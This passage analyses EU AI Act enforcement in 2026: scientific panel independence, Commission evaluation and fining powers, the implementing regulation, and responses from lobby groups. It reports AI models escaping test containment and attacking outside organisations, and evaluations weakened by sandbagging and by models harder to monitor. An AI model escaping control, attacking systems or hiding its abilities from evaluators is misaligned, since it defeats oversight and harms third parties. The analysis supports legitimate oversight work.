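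A stricter rule would have made it harder to find 60 people who understand the most advanced models, since many such experts have worked with the companies that build them. But the narrower rule carries a legal risk. ICCL warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that providers could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. It also pointed out that providers had spent years funding academics and think tanks, the kinds of people who now fill the panel.

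The rule does not cover money from advocacy groups. A research grant from FLI, for example, would not disqualify a member, but they would have to declare it if it could reasonably appear to affect their objectivity. The Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations of interest online.

The regulation's independence test covers only ties to AI providers, not ties to the AI Office. The Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November 2026, includes Alessandro Abate, the Office's new scientific adviser. If Abate still holds both positions, he can vote on an alert and then advise the Office on how to respond.

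### The panel's first months

The panel's first known contribution to a case was advisory. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

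The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work, which covers evaluations and several types of risk, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The panel must publish its rules of procedure, which can add detail to the voting rules. The rules of procedure were not on its web page in early November. The Advisory Forum, a separate body for business and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

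The Commission has not announced any qualified alerts. It has no duty to announce them, so the panel could have issued one without the public knowing.

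## Powers to evaluate models and penalise providers

An alert from the scientific panel has no effect on a provider until the Commission uses its own powers. The AI Act gives it four:

1. It can demand information. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the documentation that providers must keep and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance.
2. It can have a model tested. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, if the information it has is not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
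3. It can require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it tell a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can impose fines. The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

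The Commission does not have to use these powers in order. It can test a model for systemic risk without first asking for documents. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 sets no such condition for ordering a model's withdrawal. If a provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

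For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The 7% sometimes quoted is the maximum for prohibited AI practices, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out.

Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". But the 3% maximum fine is the same for obstruction as for other breaches, so a provider that expected a very bad result might prefer to refuse the test and pay, though the Commission could then restrict the model.

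Before August 2026, the Commission depended on providers' cooperation. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web.

### The procedural rules

The AI Act left the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines to an implementing regulation. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. FLI's reply, by Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported five parts of the draft:

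- access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and to the infrastructure it runs on
- a power to stop providers logging the Commission's tests
- interim measures, which are urgent orders made before the Commission has established an infringement
- a hearing for downstream providers that complained, before the Commission closes the case
- five-year limits for imposing fines and for collecting them

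All five are in the final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, had opposed the first four and wanted tighter time limits.

The Commission can have more than five years to fine a provider. If a provider misleads the Commission in October 2026, the Commission has until October 2031 to fine it. A further information request in October 2029 would restart the five-year period and move the deadline to October 2034. The final deadline would be October 2036, unless a court case suspended the time limit. CCIA Europe wanted information requests to pause the five-year period instead of restarting it. That would put more pressure on the Commission to finish, but would also favour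 providers that drag out a complex investigation.

FLI also made seven recommendations, and the Commission adopted little of what they asked for.

| FLI's recommendation | Adopted regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence and skill requirements for appointed evaluators | Declarations of interest and a power to dismiss; no fixed bar on past ties or later jobs |
| Interim measures at any stage, expressly including models already on the market | Only before proceedings open; models already on the market not mentioned |
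| Complainants' identity confidential by default | General protection for confidential information; identity not mentioned |
| Grounds, procedure and maximum levels for periodic penalty payments | Time limits only |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for outside groups to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluations long enough for the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not mentioned |

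### Access to the model

FLI wanted deep access because outside testers usually see only a model's answers. It cited METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, which warned in 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and testers who see only answers may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding an ability or lacks it. Evaluators who have the weights can examine the model's internal workings or retrain it slightly to bring out hidden abilities.

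CCIA Europe called the access in the draft "unlimited". It wanted the Commission to prefer APIs, the interfaces that software ordinarily uses to query a model, and to treat any access to a model as a last resort. The Act only partly supports this position, since the Office must find its information insufficient before it tests a model for compliance, but not before it investigates a systemic risk.

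The adopted regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which seems a fair limit. An API may be enough to test whether a model gives out instructions for a weapon, but probably not whether it is concealing the ability to do so.

CCIA Europe has a stronger case on logging. A provider that recorded the Commission's questions could adjust its model to pass, which is why FLI supported the ban. But logs also show who has opened or copied a model's weights, and the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect those weights from theft. The draft, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" logging. The final version drops "and remove". Like the draft, it lets the Commission restrict logging only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Commission could have a provider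 stop recording test questions but continue recording access to the weights, which would largely address both concerns.

FLI's request for versions without safeguards addresses a different gap in testing. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so testing the finished product shows how well the refusals work but may not show what the model could do if somebody got around them. The adopted rules probably cover such versions without naming them, since the Commission can ask for any access that the provider's employees have. The provider must also ensure that no technical constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A provider could still argue that a version without safeguards is a different model from the one under evaluation, an argument that explicit wording would have ruled out.

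The lack of a rule on how long evaluations should last matters less, because the Commission can already decide how much time it needs. FLI wanted more time for models with systemic risk and whenever the appointed experts asked for it. Such a rule would mainly have prevented the Commission from rushing evaluators.

### Who may test a model

The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, under the EU's procurement rules or directly from the scientific panel. FLI thought the independence rules in the Commission's draft were weaker than those of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. The Commission's draft looked back 12 months, focused on formal relationships and,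 according to Uuk, required no declaration of interests.

The final regulation requires a declaration and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. FLI had asked for both, though it wanted dismissal to be mandatory, and others may have made similar requests. FLI also wanted evaluators to remain independent throughout their appointment, but the March draft already included this, according to PPC Land.

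FLI proposed lenient rules on evaluators' past ties to providers at first, and strict ones later. Such rules would apply, for example, to an engineer whom the Commission asks to evaluate a provider's model six months after leaving that provider.

FLI's plan would allow the appointment in 2027 of an engineer who had recently worked for a provider. Until 2 August 2028, past ties to providers would not count against anyone, but the engineer could have no current ties and would have to publicly declare any from the previous three years. The adopted rule is stricter in this case. The Commission must consider contracts with providers from at least the previous 12 months, so it would have to weigh the engineer's old job and could turn the engineer down.

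In 2029, FLI's plan would automatically exclude the engineer, even from evaluating a rival's model, because the job ended less than 12 months earlier. Between one and three years after leaving, the engineer could freely evaluate other companies' models, and the Commission would weigh the old job only for the former employer's models. Under the adopted rule, the Commission would weigh the job and decide in 2029, just as it would in 2027.

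FLI reasons that few people outside the companies can do this work now and that more will be able to by 2028. The Office's trouble hiring supports the first claim, but the second is a forecast. If skilled evaluators are still scarce in August 2028, an automatic bar could leave the Commission without the people it needs, while the adopted rule lets it become stricter as more candidates appear. The lenient period also creates a legal risk, since the Act requires experts to be independent of any provider. If the Commission ignored an expert's job at a provider that ended six months earlier, a company could use this to challenge the results. The adopted rule handles both problems better, but outsiders may never learn how strictly the Commission applies it.

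FLI would also bar evaluators from working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment, including during the lenient period. An evaluator who hopes for a job with a provider has a reason to assess it favourably. But the bar could keep an engineer out of industry jobs for a year in return for a few weeks of testing, and FLI does not propose compensation. The people it hoped to attract before 2028 might therefore decline.

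The adopted regulation has no such bar. It is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts who see the unredacted case file on the provider's behalf. If they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission.

CCIA Europe wanted providers to be able to object to an evaluator, for example because of ties to a competitor. The final regulation lets them send reasoned observations. The Commission can dismiss an expert on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

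CCIA Europe also opposed using members of the scientific panel to evaluate models, and argued that the Act does not task the panel with evaluations. But Article 92 names the panel as a source of experts. The association's concern about impartiality is more reasonable, because a member could vote for an alert about a model and then test that model. The Commission can avoid this by choosing a different expert.

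### Urgent orders and continuing penalties

The Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. For instance, it can keep a model off the market.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power to order interim measures. It argued that EU law provides for such measures only for AI systems, not for models, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers the Act lacks. This is probably the most serious legal objection to the new rules, and a provider facing such an order would likely raise it in court. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model. If the power stayed, CCIA Europe wanted providers to have a right to be heard, which the interim measures provision still does not include. A short hearing soon after the order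 would have protected providers without delaying urgent action.

FLI wanted a broader power. It called the limit to the period before proceedings "an arbitrary constraint", since investigations take time and a serious risk could emerge partway through. The limit does look arbitrary, but the Commission can use Article 93 at any stage, which fills much of the gap. FLI also asked for an express mention of models already on the market. This was mostly a precaution, because under EU product law a company makes a product available every time it supplies it, so the existing wording probably covers these models.

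Periodic penalty payments are a bigger gap. They accrue until a company complies, which makes them useful against a provider that would rather pay one fine than change its model. Article 101 mentions them in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, and the regulation includes time limits for imposing them. Neither specifies when the Commission may impose one or how large it can be, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act both have express provisions.

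FLI asked the Commission to fill this gap in the implementing regulation. But CCIA Europe's argument about interim measures also applies here, because Article 101 authorises the Commission only to set procedures for decisions on fines. Adding new grounds for fines and new maximum levels would probably require amending the Act. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 without adding them.

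### Complainants, providers and the public

A company that builds a customer service tool on another company's model may have to close if it loses access. FLI feared that such companies would not dare to complain about their supplier, which could retaliate with higher prices or worse service. FLI wanted the Commission to keep a complainant's identity confidential unless the Commission gave reasons for disclosing it. Under the final rules, a complainant can ask the Commission to treat its name as confidential, but the Commission may disclose information if it finds an overriding interest. The protection FLI proposed would have encouraged more complaints, though the details of a complaint could still reveal who made it.

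CCIA Europe objected even to requiring the Commission to hear complainants before it closes a case, and said the decision should be at the Commission's discretion. The Commission still decides whether to close the case, since it only has to hear the complainants first.

CCIA Europe had more success with deadlines. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The final minimum is 21 days, and providers can request more. The 50-page limit on replies, which excludes annexes of evidence, did not change.

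FLI wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each completed evaluation, with trade secrets removed. It argued that journalists, civil society and the European Parliament could not otherwise judge how well the Commission was enforcing the Act. The argument is sound, but a description of how evaluators got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker. A summary might therefore also have to leave out the method and report only the type of risk and the result.

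FLI also wanted outside groups to be able to submit evidence during proceedings, as interested third parties can in EU competition cases. The Office accepts public complaints, but the regulation gives outside groups no formal role once a case is open.

### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Commissioner Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside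 evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring that one.

The most important cases so far concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

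Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, FLI's newsletter reported that the Commission had asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act's definition of a GPAI model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, an unreleased model could break into another company's systems without its developer breaching the GPAI rules. The exclusion would not apply if the model was already on the market.

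Virkkunen says existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this view, because at least one duty, to tell the Commission that a model will cross the computation threshold, can begin before release. But this does not show that every other duty begins then too.

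The answer matters to FLI, which justified its requests for longer evaluations and for model versions without safeguards partly by pointing to how evaluators test models before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not demand access to a model until it was on the market, when people might already be using it.

Timing is another obstacle to a fine, because both incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines and while its promise of good-faith treatment still covered OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the Code of Practice. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that weaknesses in their security or risk assessment had continued after 2 August, or that their answers to its requests were misleading.

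In an open letter, three other organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the Commission's full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk summarised the letter in FLI's newsletter on 24 November.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.
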